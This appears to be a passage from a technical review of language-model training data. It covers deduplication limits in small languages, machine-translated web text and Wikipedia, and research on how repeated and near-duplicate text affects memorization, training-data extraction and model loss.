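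Scientific and technical documents fell from 25.11% of the collection to 19.49% at this step. If those shares hold for the whole corpus, the program removed about 37% of such documents, compared with 13% of all others. Many of those removed may have been calculators and conversion tables, but the result is hard to reconcile with the team's aim of protecting technical writing. The team also reports that models learned less well without this step, so it evidently removed a lot of useless text.

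*Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) describes a system that also uses embeddings within a single page, to remove passages unrelated to the rest of the document. It uses one multilingual embedding model and needs no separate rules for each language. The paper gives examples in Chinese, French and Spanish. The system would have more trouble recognising a notice as boilerplate if it was about the page's own subject.

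### Small languages and other scripts

The Tencent and CuraWeb studies both relied largely on English text, and neither tested whether its settings work for a multilingual corpus.

Tencent's rule measures length in characters, and 512 characters of Chinese hold far more content than 512 of English, so the 100-character minimum would protect much longer notices in Chinese. Splitting text at sentence-ending punctuation is also unreliable in languages such as Thai, which often mark the end of a sentence with a space.

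The rule's effect also depends on corpus size. It would reduce a 100-character footer on 5,000 English pages to one copy, apart from any that the final check protects. It would keep 11 copies of the same footer on a Lombard site with 30 pages, because it treats rarer repeats as potentially valuable. In a language with little text, those copies take up a larger share of the corpus. Frequency may also be a poor sign of boilerplate where most documents come from religious sites, because a Bible verse can recur on many of them and still be some of the best prose available in the language.

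The error rates for embeddings are unknown outside English. CuraWeb's points reflect how often GPT-4o rejected English pairs at each level of similarity, and an embedding model that has seen little Lombard may give high scores to unrelated Lombard pages. Before setting the points for each language, developers would need speakers to judge pairs in it. The speakers would also have to decide whether two bot-written articles about different villages are duplicates, when the names and population figures may be the only information in either.

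## Pages machine-translated into many languages

Methods that compare wording cannot match a page with its translation. Even if shared names and numbers gave an English article and its Finnish translation a Jaccard similarity of 0.01, the chance of FineWeb's MinHash settings matching them would be less than one in a trillion. A lower threshold would not help, because many unrelated pages share just as much wording.

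Two translations of an article into the same language can also escape deduplication. If two sites translate the same 1,000-word article with different programs, and the results differ in 100 evenly spaced words, their similarity is about 500 / 1,500, or 0.33, and the chance of a match is 0.2%.

### Plug-ins and advertising

Website owners can install plug-ins that translate each page into other languages. If each translation has its own address, a crawler can fetch them all. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) cites an observation by the makers of ParaCrawl, one of the parallel corpora in the 2021 audit. In small languages that popular translation systems support, simple rules to filter out text from common plug-ins removed most of the sentence pairs they had collected.

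Advertising gives some sites a reason to translate everything. A cheap article can earn a little money in every language, and machine translation costs almost nothing. Free machine translation has been available online since 1997, so many of these pages were probably translated by systems much worse than today's.

Machine-translated pages make up a larger share of the data in languages that have fewer pages to begin with. If 1,000 English sites with 200 pages each are translated into 50 languages, each language gains 200,000 pages. Those pages would make up 0.4% of the total in a language that already had 50 million pages, and 80% in one that had 50,000.

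### Joining sentences into groups

Thompson and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, measured how many languages the same sentence appears in, which they call multi-way parallelism. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots. Its makers had used LASER, a program that gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, even across languages. They paired sentences whose embeddings were close and scored each pair.

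The team then joined the pairs into groups of translations:

1. Take the pairs in order, starting with the highest score.
2. If neither sentence is in a group yet, start a new group with both.
3. If only one is in a group, add the other to that group.
4. If both already have a group, skip the pair.
5. At the end, keep only one sentence per language in each group.

For example, "hello" and "hola" form a group, and the pair "hello" and "olá" adds Portuguese to it. Because of step 4, two existing groups never merge, so some groups are too small. If an English–Spanish pair and a French–Portuguese pair have each started a group, a later English–French match does not join the groups, even if all four sentences are translations of one another.

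The resulting dataset contains 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, sorted into 2.2 billion groups. The table compares groups of different sizes. The length and topic figures are for English sentences only.

| Languages in group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Estimated translation quality | Average length in characters | Conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
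| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

Groups of translations in three or more languages contain 57.1% of the sentences. Parallelism, the number of languages in which a sentence appears, is higher for small languages, averaging 8.6 in the ten smallest and 4.0 in the ten largest.

The quality scores come from CometQE, a model trained on people's ratings of translations. The team used it to score a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions. On average, pairs from groups of eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower than pairs from groups of two. The gap was smallest for Japanese to English (3.3 points) and largest for Chinese to English (8.8 points). Shorter sentences alone do not explain it.

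Professional linguists sorted 10,000 random English sentences into 20 topics. As the number of languages in a group of translations rose, the share of conversation and opinion nearly doubled, while business, news and law became less common. The groups with more languages contain short sentences that are hard to classify without context, which may explain some of this shift. Under the classification guidelines, both a line about a fictional warrior and a complaint on a forum counted as conversation and opinion.

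Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the highly parallel sentences in this category. Most came from articles that needed little expertise or effort, on subjects such as deciding to be happy and tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of being a translation, so the team concluded that people had written the articles in English and used software to translate them into other languages.

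### What the groups imply about the whole web

The 57.1% is a share of sentences that have at least one translation in ccMatrix, so it does not mean that most of the web is machine-translated. In the underlying crawls, only 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French sentences had a translation. These figures also include originals. If every group contains its original, about two-thirds of the 6.4 billion sentences are translations.

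Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in smaller languages, but their evidence is weakest for the smallest ones. The ccMatrix paper reports the total number of sentences for only 54 of the 90 languages, so nobody can calculate what share of the text in the other 36 has a translation. Those 36 include the ten languages with an average parallelism of 8.6. For these ten, the data shows that translated sentences tend to exist in many languages, but not how common they are.

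The evidence that software did the translating is also indirect. Machine translation would be expected to produce low quality scores, but the team measured quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. In a small language, a highly parallel sentence may well be a Bible verse that a person translated. Religious text makes up 3.4% of the English sentences in groups of two and 5.4% in groups of eight or more.

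The way ccMatrix was built could make the estimates too high or too low. LASER gave machine translations similarity scores about 2.8 points higher than human translations of the same sentences, so ccMatrix probably contains too many machine translations. Common Crawl may also find translated pages more easily, since sites often link to their own translations. On the other hand, LASER misses more translations in small languages.

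The role of advertising is the least certain part, because it rests mainly on the 100 sentences the team looked up. But the pattern across languages is strong enough that anyone building a corpus in a small language should expect a lot of machine-translated text. The amount may be different today, since the crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

### Newer measurements

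Recent studies of the web mostly count text from language models, which overlaps only partly with machine-translated text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for errors in their detection programs. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with enough text contained text generated or edited by a language model. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

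The 17.0% figure combines all languages other than English, and large languages supply most of those pages. The average could therefore stay low even if nearly every page in a small language were machine-translated, so the figure is consistent with the finding that small languages have more machine-translated text.

The correction also makes the figure a poor guide to older translations. Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, assuming that hardly any of those pages contained AI text. The method will therefore tend to count a flagged machine translation from 2019 as a false alarm. A page that a language model translated in 2026 fits their definition of AI text, but the estimate does not separate it from a page that a model wrote from scratch.

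The second release of HPLT gives a more direct but rougher figure. Burchell and colleagues used a classifier that sorts documents by type, and it labelled 3.3% of the English documents as machine-translated. The classifier's average F1 across all its categories was 77% on the five languages it was trained on and 66% on 11 others. The English figure is also a poor guide to smaller languages, which receive more translations than they supply if most originals are in English.

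For version 3.0, Oepen and colleagues had readers count very obvious machine translation as "unnatural" text. The results therefore include no separate figure for translation, and readers would probably have counted a fluent translation as natural.

### Machine translation on Wikipedia

Developers often treat Wikipedia as clean text, and in some languages it supplies most of the corpus. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) reports systematic differences in data quality between the non-English editions, regardless of their size.

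*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes a contributor to Italian Wikipedia who had created 57 articles that one AI detector flagged and another did not. The contributor noted that the articles were translations from French Wikipedia. An AI-written article can also spread through translation, and each new version makes its source harder to trace. The Cebuano and Swedish editions also contain millions of pages that contributors created automatically, though pages that software fills in from a database are not translations.

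*"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, March 2026) quotes a report by Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media. According to the report, Wikipedia's editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations introduced errors.

These cases show how machine translations enter Wikipedia, but not how much of any small edition they make up. The harm is probably greatest in small editions, where a few productive contributors can write a large share of the articles and fewer editors check them.

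### When translated text helps

Translated text may still be useful for training, despite the bad translations on the web. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) tested this by translating about 4 billion tokens of English into Indonesian and Tamil. Half of the English came from FineWeb-Edu, 40% from a mixed corpus called Dolma and 10% from Wikipedia.

For each language, they trained small models of three sizes, from 124 to 774 million parameters, on either native or translated text. The native sets had 4.3 billion tokens for Indonesian and 5 billion for Tamil, and the translated sets had 2.9 billion and 4.8 billion. They then trained the translated-text models further on 1 billion tokens of native Indonesian or 2.5 billion of native Tamil.

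The table gives the largest models' accuracy in percent. In the grammar test, a model chooses between a correct and an incorrect sentence, so guessing would score 50. In the inference test, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Native text only | Translated text only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
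| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Tamil inference | 43.4 | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

The Indonesian model trained only on translated text did no better than chance on grammar. Adding native text helped considerably, and the resulting models predicted unseen native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they also beat models trained on twice as much native text. The models trained on both kinds of text had more training text in total, but providing that extra text is the practical reason to use translation, since a small language may have no more native text to add.

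The sentiment and inference results may be too favourable to translation. Before these tests, Velasco and Roque gave every model extra training on English examples translated in the same way as the main training text. This may have favoured models already trained on such translations, because the examples resembled their earlier training text. The toxicity test also used translated examples, but the native model still had a clear lead. Recognising an insult probably depends on usage that English sources do not contain.

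The team also used a language model to simplify the English before translating it. Models trained on these translations were worse at predicting native text, perhaps because the simplified English had 25% fewer distinct words. The short, predictable sentences that are most often translated on the web may therefore be less useful for training.

A much larger project, *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026), has since translated 155 million English documents that a quality classifier had rated highly into 36 languages. The translations total about 4.8 trillion tokens and include 182 times as much Maltese text as HPLT 3.0 does.

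In five larger languages, including Danish and Italian, models trained on the translations needed 72% fewer tokens to match models trained on HPLT's second release. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher. The English originals had passed a much stricter filter than the HPLT text, so this does not show that translated text is better than native text of the same quality. Many of the tests were translated from English too, which may favour models trained on translated text.

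On tests written for Norwegian, by contrast, models trained on native text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. People who compared the fluency of pairs of models also preferred the native-text model more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, though the Spanish result is based on only 20 judgements. Idahl and colleagues recommend using translations to supplement native text, but they did not test this approach on the smallest languages in their corpus.

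Developers who translate training text themselves have control that they lack over translations found on the web. They can choose good documents and a good translation system, decide how much of the result to use, record which text is translated, and arrange the documents for training. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a similar corpus in ten languages, in which each training sequence contains several documents that are not translations of one another.

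On the web, by contrast, site owners choose what to translate according to their own interests, and pages often do not say that software translated them. A deliberate translation can also lose its label. Idahl and colleagues warn that future crawls may collect text from their corpus, and that developers could then unknowingly train translation systems on it.

### Detecting translations by the number of languages

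Thompson and colleagues suggest using multi-way parallelism as a filter. A developer would group translations of the same sentence, as they did, and discard sentences that appear in more than a chosen number of languages. The grouping took about a day on one large cloud computer, but it relied on existing sentence pairs from ccMatrix. For a new crawl, a developer would first have to compute embeddings for billions of sentences and search for matches. Thompson and colleagues did not train models on filtered text, so the benefit is untested.

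The cut-off is hard to choose. Discarding groups of eight or more languages would remove 11.7% of the sentences and leave all the translations in smaller groups. Even a cut-off of three would miss an article translated only from French into Italian, but it would remove more than half of the sentences, including careful human translations of laws, manuals and religious texts. In languages where most of the clean text is the Bible, it could remove nearly everything worth keeping.

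The filter also cannot distinguish an original from its translations, because the grouping does not record which sentence came first. If a developer discards a whole group, the original is lost too. Keeping only the English sentence would often preserve the original of a mass-produced article, but if a plug-in had translated a Finnish news story into English, it would keep the translation and discard the original.

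A page can appear to have fewer translations than it does because the crawl missed some of them. Suppose a page exists in 20 languages and the crawler has an independent 10% chance of capturing each version. A captured version will then have an average of 1.9 others in the crawl, and a 14% chance of having none. Combining many snapshots reduces this problem, but in small languages, LASER's poorer matching and wrong language labels can still split up groups of translations.

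Even a perfect count of languages would not measure quality. It would flag all of MultiSynt/MT, including the parts that improved the models, and miss a poor article that a language model had written directly in Swahili. Plug-in rules cover fewer cases but take less computation, and they don't delete a human translation just because it exists in many languages. If the rules look for traces in a page's HTML, developers have to apply them before text extraction removes it.

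## How repeated text affects memorization and model performance

Text repeated many times in a corpus can cause two problems. A model may memorize a passage and reproduce it word for word. It may also become worse at predicting new text, because it trained on copies instead of fresh documents. The number of copies affects each problem differently, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

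Word-for-word reproduction matters mainly for privacy and copyright. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI included a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4, given the opening sentences of articles, reproduced large parts of the originals.

### Testing whether a model has memorized a passage

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out a test that many later studies follow:

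1. Take a passage from the training data, such as 100 tokens.
2. Give the model everything except the last 50 tokens.
3. Let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token.
4. Count the passage as memorized if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces s when prompted with a k-token string that directly precedes s in the training data. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in the data studied.

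This test requires the training data, so in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call the result "discoverable" memorization. They reserve "extractable" for text that someone can get out of a model without having the training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead measure how far a model's responses overlap with its training data when nobody is trying to extract it.

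Memorization tests that always choose the most probable token can miss memorized text, because they produce only one continuation per prompt and a user can ask many times and get different ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes newer tests that estimate how many attempts it would take to extract a passage, and cites work that reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models.

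Measurements of memorization can also count text that a model never saw. For example, any good model can continue a list of numbers it has never seen. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* warns against deciding what was in the training data by looking only for exact word sequences.

Developers cannot rely on a small trial model to predict which sequences a large one will memorize. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, could reproduce 32-token continuations from their training data. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 96% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model had memorized, but these shared sequences made up only 20% of what the larger model had memorized. A 1.4-billion-parameter model had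 memorized only 55% of the 12-billion-parameter model's memorized sequences.

### The early evidence

Lee and colleagues, whose methods for finding repeated text are described above, provided the first strong evidence that deduplication reduces memorization. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on deduplicated versions of it, then generated text from each model without a prompt. More than 1% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 belonged to passages copied from the training data. The share was about ten times lower for the models trained on deduplicated data.

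The models trained on deduplicated data were no worse at predicting new text, and some had up to 10% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Duplicates also make this kind of measurement less reliable. The sentence about wedding designs that occurs 61,036 times in C4's training text also occurs 61 times in the text set aside for testing, which gives an undeserved advantage to a model that has memorized it.

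Carlini and colleagues then measured how memorization depends on the number of copies. They used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and the models' training corpus, the Pile, which contains 825 gigabytes of books, web text, code and other material. They drew 1,000 passages of each length from each of many narrow bands of copy counts, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861, because a random sample would have contained hardly any passages with hundreds of copies. They tested about 500,000 passages in total.

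The share of passages that a model could complete rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Cutting 800 copies to 400 therefore lowers the risk by about as much as cutting 8 to 4. Models did reproduce passages with only a few copies, though rarely, and Carlini and colleagues warn that deduplication cannot prevent all leaks.

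Larger models and longer prompts had a similar effect. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. The sample was deliberately weighted heavily toward duplicated text, so these percentages are much higher than the share of the whole Pile that the models had memorized.

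To check that the models were recalling text and not just guessing well, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on other web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, common phrases and similar text.

Carlini and colleagues' copy counts were probably too low because they included only exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile also had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens changed. For 10% of them, there were as many near-copies as exact copies. If near-copies also help a model memorize a passage, they caused some of the effect that Carlini and colleagues attributed to exact copies.

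### Deduplicated models that still memorized

Nasr and colleagues tested Pythia models, which other researchers had trained. Some sizes of Pythia come in two versions, one trained on the Pile and one on a deduplicated copy of it. Nasr and colleagues prompted each model with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens, then used a suffix array to search the training data for 50-token sequences from the output. They used the rate at which new matches appeared to estimate the minimum number the model would produce in total.

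| Model | Training text | Share of output memorized | Different sequences found | Estimated minimum in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Original | 0.453% | 811,000 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B | Deduplicated | 0.578% | 838,000 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | Original | 0.548% | 1,281,000 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | Deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,314,000 | 6.76 million |

Deduplication lowered the estimated total of memorized sequences by 5% for the smaller model and by almost nothing for the larger one. The deduplicated models produced memorized text slightly more often. These estimates are rough. For one GPT-Neo model, the same method gave an estimate of 3.6 million sequences, but the team later extracted more than 30 million by generating 500 times as much text, so a 5% difference is too small to interpret. Still, the table shows nothing close to the tenfold reduction that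 Lee and colleagues found.

Nasr and colleagues blame deduplication that was too coarse. Comparing whole documents leaves repeated passages in place when the rest of each document is different. For example, if thousands of news articles end with the same subscription notice, the model is trained on that notice thousands of times. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different corpora and models, so the deduplication method may not account for the whole gap.

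### How much an altered copy counts

Deduplication can also miss copies that have changed slightly. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such copies contribute to memorization. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide whether to include each one. They added each selected passage to the training data with several altered copies, then continued training four existing models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters.

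Their measure of memorization is more sensitive than word-for-word reproduction. It uses the probabilities that a model gives to each token to guess which passages were in its training data, a method called a membership inference attack. The more easily the attack separates the selected passages from the others, the more strongly the model has memorized them. By repeating the training with different numbers of exact copies, the team could convert each result into an equivalent number:

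ρ = exact copies that would have the same effect / altered copies used

For instance, if ten altered copies had the same effect as six exact ones, ρ would be 0.6. The table gives results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of one copy (ρ) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
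| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The other models gave similar results, at least 0.60 with 10 tokens replaced and at least 0.13 with 50 replaced. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. A passage with 15 random tokens makes little sense, but it still added more to the model's memory of the original than any paraphrase did. Paraphrases that kept more of the original's four-token sequences also added more. Ntumba (2026) writes in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, a summary from the researchers' own university, that reworded text contributes nearly as much as exact copies. That is true of small edits but not of paraphrases.

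Shilov and colleagues further trained fairly small existing models, and they note that larger models might rely more on meaning. A membership inference attack can also succeed on text that a model would never reproduce, but they checked approximate reproduction too and found that altered copies contributed to it in a similar way.

Researchers measured how common altered copies are in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which MinHash had already removed near-identical documents. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the corpus for altered copies. Scaling up to the whole corpus, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 additional copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 altered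 copies per sequence within 20 edits. They chose heavily repeated sequences to show that the problem exists, so an average sequence has far fewer near-copies.

### What this means for mirrors and templates

A mirror often changes only the text around an article. If it adds enough text of its own, MinHash usually misses the duplicate, and every passage in the article stays in the training data as an exact copy that counts fully toward memorization. A search for repeated 50-token passages would still find these copies.

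MinHash would usually miss a copy of an article with one word in 20 replaced, and a 50-token search would find nothing because no run of identical words is long enough. But only about 5% of the text has changed, so the results for GPT-Neo suggest that each such copy adds more than 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

Training on templated pages mostly reinforces the wording they share. The two flight advertisements from C4 differ in eight of about 45 words, or 18%. Based on the results for random replacements, each page might add roughly 0.4 times as much to the memorization of another as an exact copy would, so 1,000 such pages might have the effect of about 400 exact copies. This assumes that the effect keeps adding up over so many pages, which the experiment did not test.

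In the experiment, each altered copy had its own random changes, so most copies still contained any given token of the original. Pages made from a template instead differ in the same places every time, where values such as phone numbers are inserted. Hundreds of pages from a phone lookup site can teach a model how the listings are worded, but if a particular number is on only one page, the other pages don't reinforce it. The model is more likely to memorize the number if several lookup sites publish it, or if the crawler collects the same page many times. Similarly, SlimPajama contains a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow almost the same template, and a mirror of Wikipedia would repeat each commune's own details as well as the template.

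### What repetition costs in performance

Copies take up training that could have gone to new text, but the damage does not simply grow with the number of repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. In every run with repetition, 90% of the training tokens came from documents the model saw once, and the other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents it saw R times each.

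The team kept the total amount of repeated text constant and changed only how many times each piece was repeated. Their standard run used 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, about 690 million of them repeated. Those 690 million could be, for example, 69 million tokens shown ten times or 690,000 tokens shown a thousand times.

Each model's score is its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, on about 150 million tokens of text that was in none of the training data. Loss was highest at intermediate numbers of repeats. The smallest model did worst when it saw a pool of about 50,000 tokens 1,400 times, and the largest did worst when it saw about 4.5 million tokens 155 times. In these worst cases, loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition.

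A likely reason for the peak is that a mid-sized pool is too large to memorize without using much of the model's capacity, but is repeated often enough for the model to learn its accidental features. A large pool repeated only a few times does little harm because training on it is not very different from training on new text. A tiny pool also does little harm, since the model can memorize it without giving up much capacity.

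Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in linear regression, a much simpler statistical method. They gave the model only some of the variables that determine the result. All copies of an example have the same values for the hidden variables, so a coincidence in one example looks like a pattern when the example recurs. A peak can therefore arise without anything specific to language models, though its cause may be different in the two cases.

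### Converting loss into wasted compute

An increase of a few percent in loss sounds small. To make its cost clearer, the team asked how much computation a run without repetition would have needed to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve to the six standard runs without repetition, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

loss without repetition = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

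The first number is the loss that the curve would approach with unlimited computation. Reading the curve backwards turns any measured loss into an amount of computation, and the compute-equivalent loss is:

1 − computation needed without repetition / computation actually used

The 344-million-parameter model used about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93. For 67% of that computation, the curve gives 3.01. The worst repeated run had a loss of about 3.01, so its compute-equivalent loss is 33%. The curve is so flat that a difference of less than 3% in loss corresponds to a third of the computation.

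In the worst cases, the compute-equivalent loss was 19% for the two smallest models, 21% for the next two, 26% for the model with 153 million parameters and 33% for the largest. The data cannot show that the waste would be much greater in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The curve has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to only six points, and an error of 1% in a model's distance from the minimum loss changes the estimated computation by about 3%. Chudnovsky and colleagues regard the peak as well established and the exact percentages as estimates.

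Their formula for where the peak lies has a more obvious limit:

most damaging number of repeats = 2.31 × 10^10 × (number of parameters)^(−0.96)

For a model with 7 billion parameters, 20 times larger than any trained in the study, the formula gives about eight repeats. It gives one repeat at roughly 60 billion parameters and less than one for larger models, which is impossible. So either the formula must stop holding at some model size, or a 10% share of repeated text must no longer be enough to cause the worst damage.

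The paper also states that the size of the most damaging pool grows faster than computation, but in its own fit the size grows as computation to the power of 0.93, which is slightly slower. The size does grow faster than the number of training tokens.

The experiment repeated complete documents exactly, at a single rate in each run. A real corpus mixes pages that occur twice with notices that occur a million times, and many of its copies are altered. Removing exact copies cut CuraWeb's English collection by 78%, so a raw crawl contains far more repetition than the 10% in these runs. The results are most relevant to text that remains after deduplication. If a developer removes copies only within each of 100 snapshots, a page that the crawler fetched every time can still occur 100 times, which is close to the worst number of repetitions for the largest model in the experiment.

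### Repeating a whole corpus

Developers with too little text often train on all of it more than once. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that training on a whole corpus up to about four times barely reduces performance. Their own experiment found much greater damage, which is compatible with that finding because the repetition was uneven. In the worst case for their largest model, the training data included a small set of documents 155 times and everything else once.

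In Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiment, every repeated document replaced a new one. A developer who has only 2 billion tokens of Icelandic has no new Icelandic text to use instead, so they can repeat the text, train less or add other languages. Whether repeated text replaces new text also matters for rehydration, in which developers deliberately repeat selected documents after deduplication.

Repetition can increase memorization even when it does little harm to performance. Nasr and colleagues ran their extraction test on models that had made different numbers of passes over parts of C4. They could extract a larger share of the training data from models that had made more passes. Four passes may therefore be a good choice for a corpus of public laws but a poor one for a corpus with many names and addresses.

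### Do models memorize small languages more?

Models may memorize more in languages with little text, because developers may repeat those corpora more often and because much of the text consists of Bible verses or bot-written articles, which can recur many times. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites evidence that translation systems for languages with extremely little data can retrieve sentences from their training text. The usual automatic scores for translation quality would not reveal this. But the same survey calls the subject extremely under-explored, and the direct measurements conflict.

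*Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study, covering 95 languages and two model families trained on mC4. mGPT writes text from left to right, and mT5 fills in gaps. The team sampled up to 50,000 passages per language, checked whether the models could reproduce 15 tokens from each, and measured the probability the models assigned to those tokens.

If small languages were always the most memorized, memorization would fall steadily as the amount of training text rose. Across all the languages, there was hardly any such pattern for exact reproduction, and models memorized many low-resource languages less than large ones. The team then compared only languages that a model represents in similar ways, using this correlation:

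ρ_G = Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ)(tᵢ − tⱼ) / √(Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ)² × Σ(tᵢ − tⱼ)²)

Here m is how strongly a model has memorized a language, and t is the number of training tokens in that language. Each sum covers the pairs of languages that are similar enough. A negative result means that, in these pairs, the language with less text tends to be memorized more.

| Model | Exact reproduction, all languages | Probability, all languages | Exact reproduction, similar languages | Probability, similar languages |
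|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT-101 | −0.13 | −0.36 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.22 | −0.39 | −0.49 | −0.63 |
| mGPT 13B | 0.18 | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.78 |
| mT5-small | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.53 |
| mT5-base | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| mT5-large | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

mGPT tends to memorize the smaller of two similar languages more than the larger one. This pattern is clear when memorization is measured by probability but varies a lot when it is measured by exact reproduction. mT5 shows no consistent pattern. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models' different designs may explain this difference.

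The probability results are also only indirect evidence of memorization. A model can assign a passage high probability because it has memorized it or because the passage is easy to predict, as a templated article is. Using 15 tokens also makes languages harder to compare, because tokenizers split some of them into much smaller pieces. Gemma's tokenizer uses about four tokens per word for Armenian, so 15 tokens are fewer than four words. The team filtered out noisy text and took random samples, but did not compare passages with the same number of copies in each language.

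In *Memorization is Language-Sensitive*, Satvaty, Visman and colleagues (2025) used the same texts in five languages to avoid differences in content. They tested Pythia on European Parliament proceedings, which were part of its training data. They also trained it further on medical documents it had not seen before and tested it on those. The table gives the share of passages that the 1-billion-parameter model continued almost or completely correctly for 16 tokens.

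| Language | Parliament, from original training | Medical documents, after one further pass |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00% | 32.97% |
| Dutch | 0.14% | 23.38% |
| Slovenian | 0.11% | 26.59% |
| Polish | 0.40% | 27.42% |
| Czech | 0.22% | 24.72% |

The order of languages by memorization reversed between the two datasets, with English the least memorized in the parliamentary text and the most memorized in the medical text. Satvaty and colleagues suggest that the model's long, mostly English training overwrote more of the English text it had memorized early on, and that its greater proficiency in English then helped it learn new English documents.

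The test may explain part of the pattern in the first column. The team gave longer prompts in languages that need more tokens, but required 16 tokens of output in every language. Pythia's tokenizer uses about 2.3 times as many tokens for Polish as for English, so a correct Polish answer had to cover less than half as much content. English still came first on the medical documents despite the harder test, which makes that result more convincing.

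Satvaty and colleagues also found that further training lowered perplexity more in the other four languages than in English, and concluded that those four are more vulnerable to membership inference attacks. However, they measured this on text the model had trained on. A model that is poor at Polish may improve on all Polish text, including text it has never seen, in which case the drop in perplexity would not help an attacker tell which texts were in the training data. None of the four languages is truly low-resource, though each made up less than 1% of the model's training data.

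*The Model's Language Matters* (2025) compared English, Spanish, French and Italian and found the most leakage in Italian. It linked the differences to how repetitive each language is and how the tokenizer splits it, so the amount of text is probably not the main factor, even among large languages.

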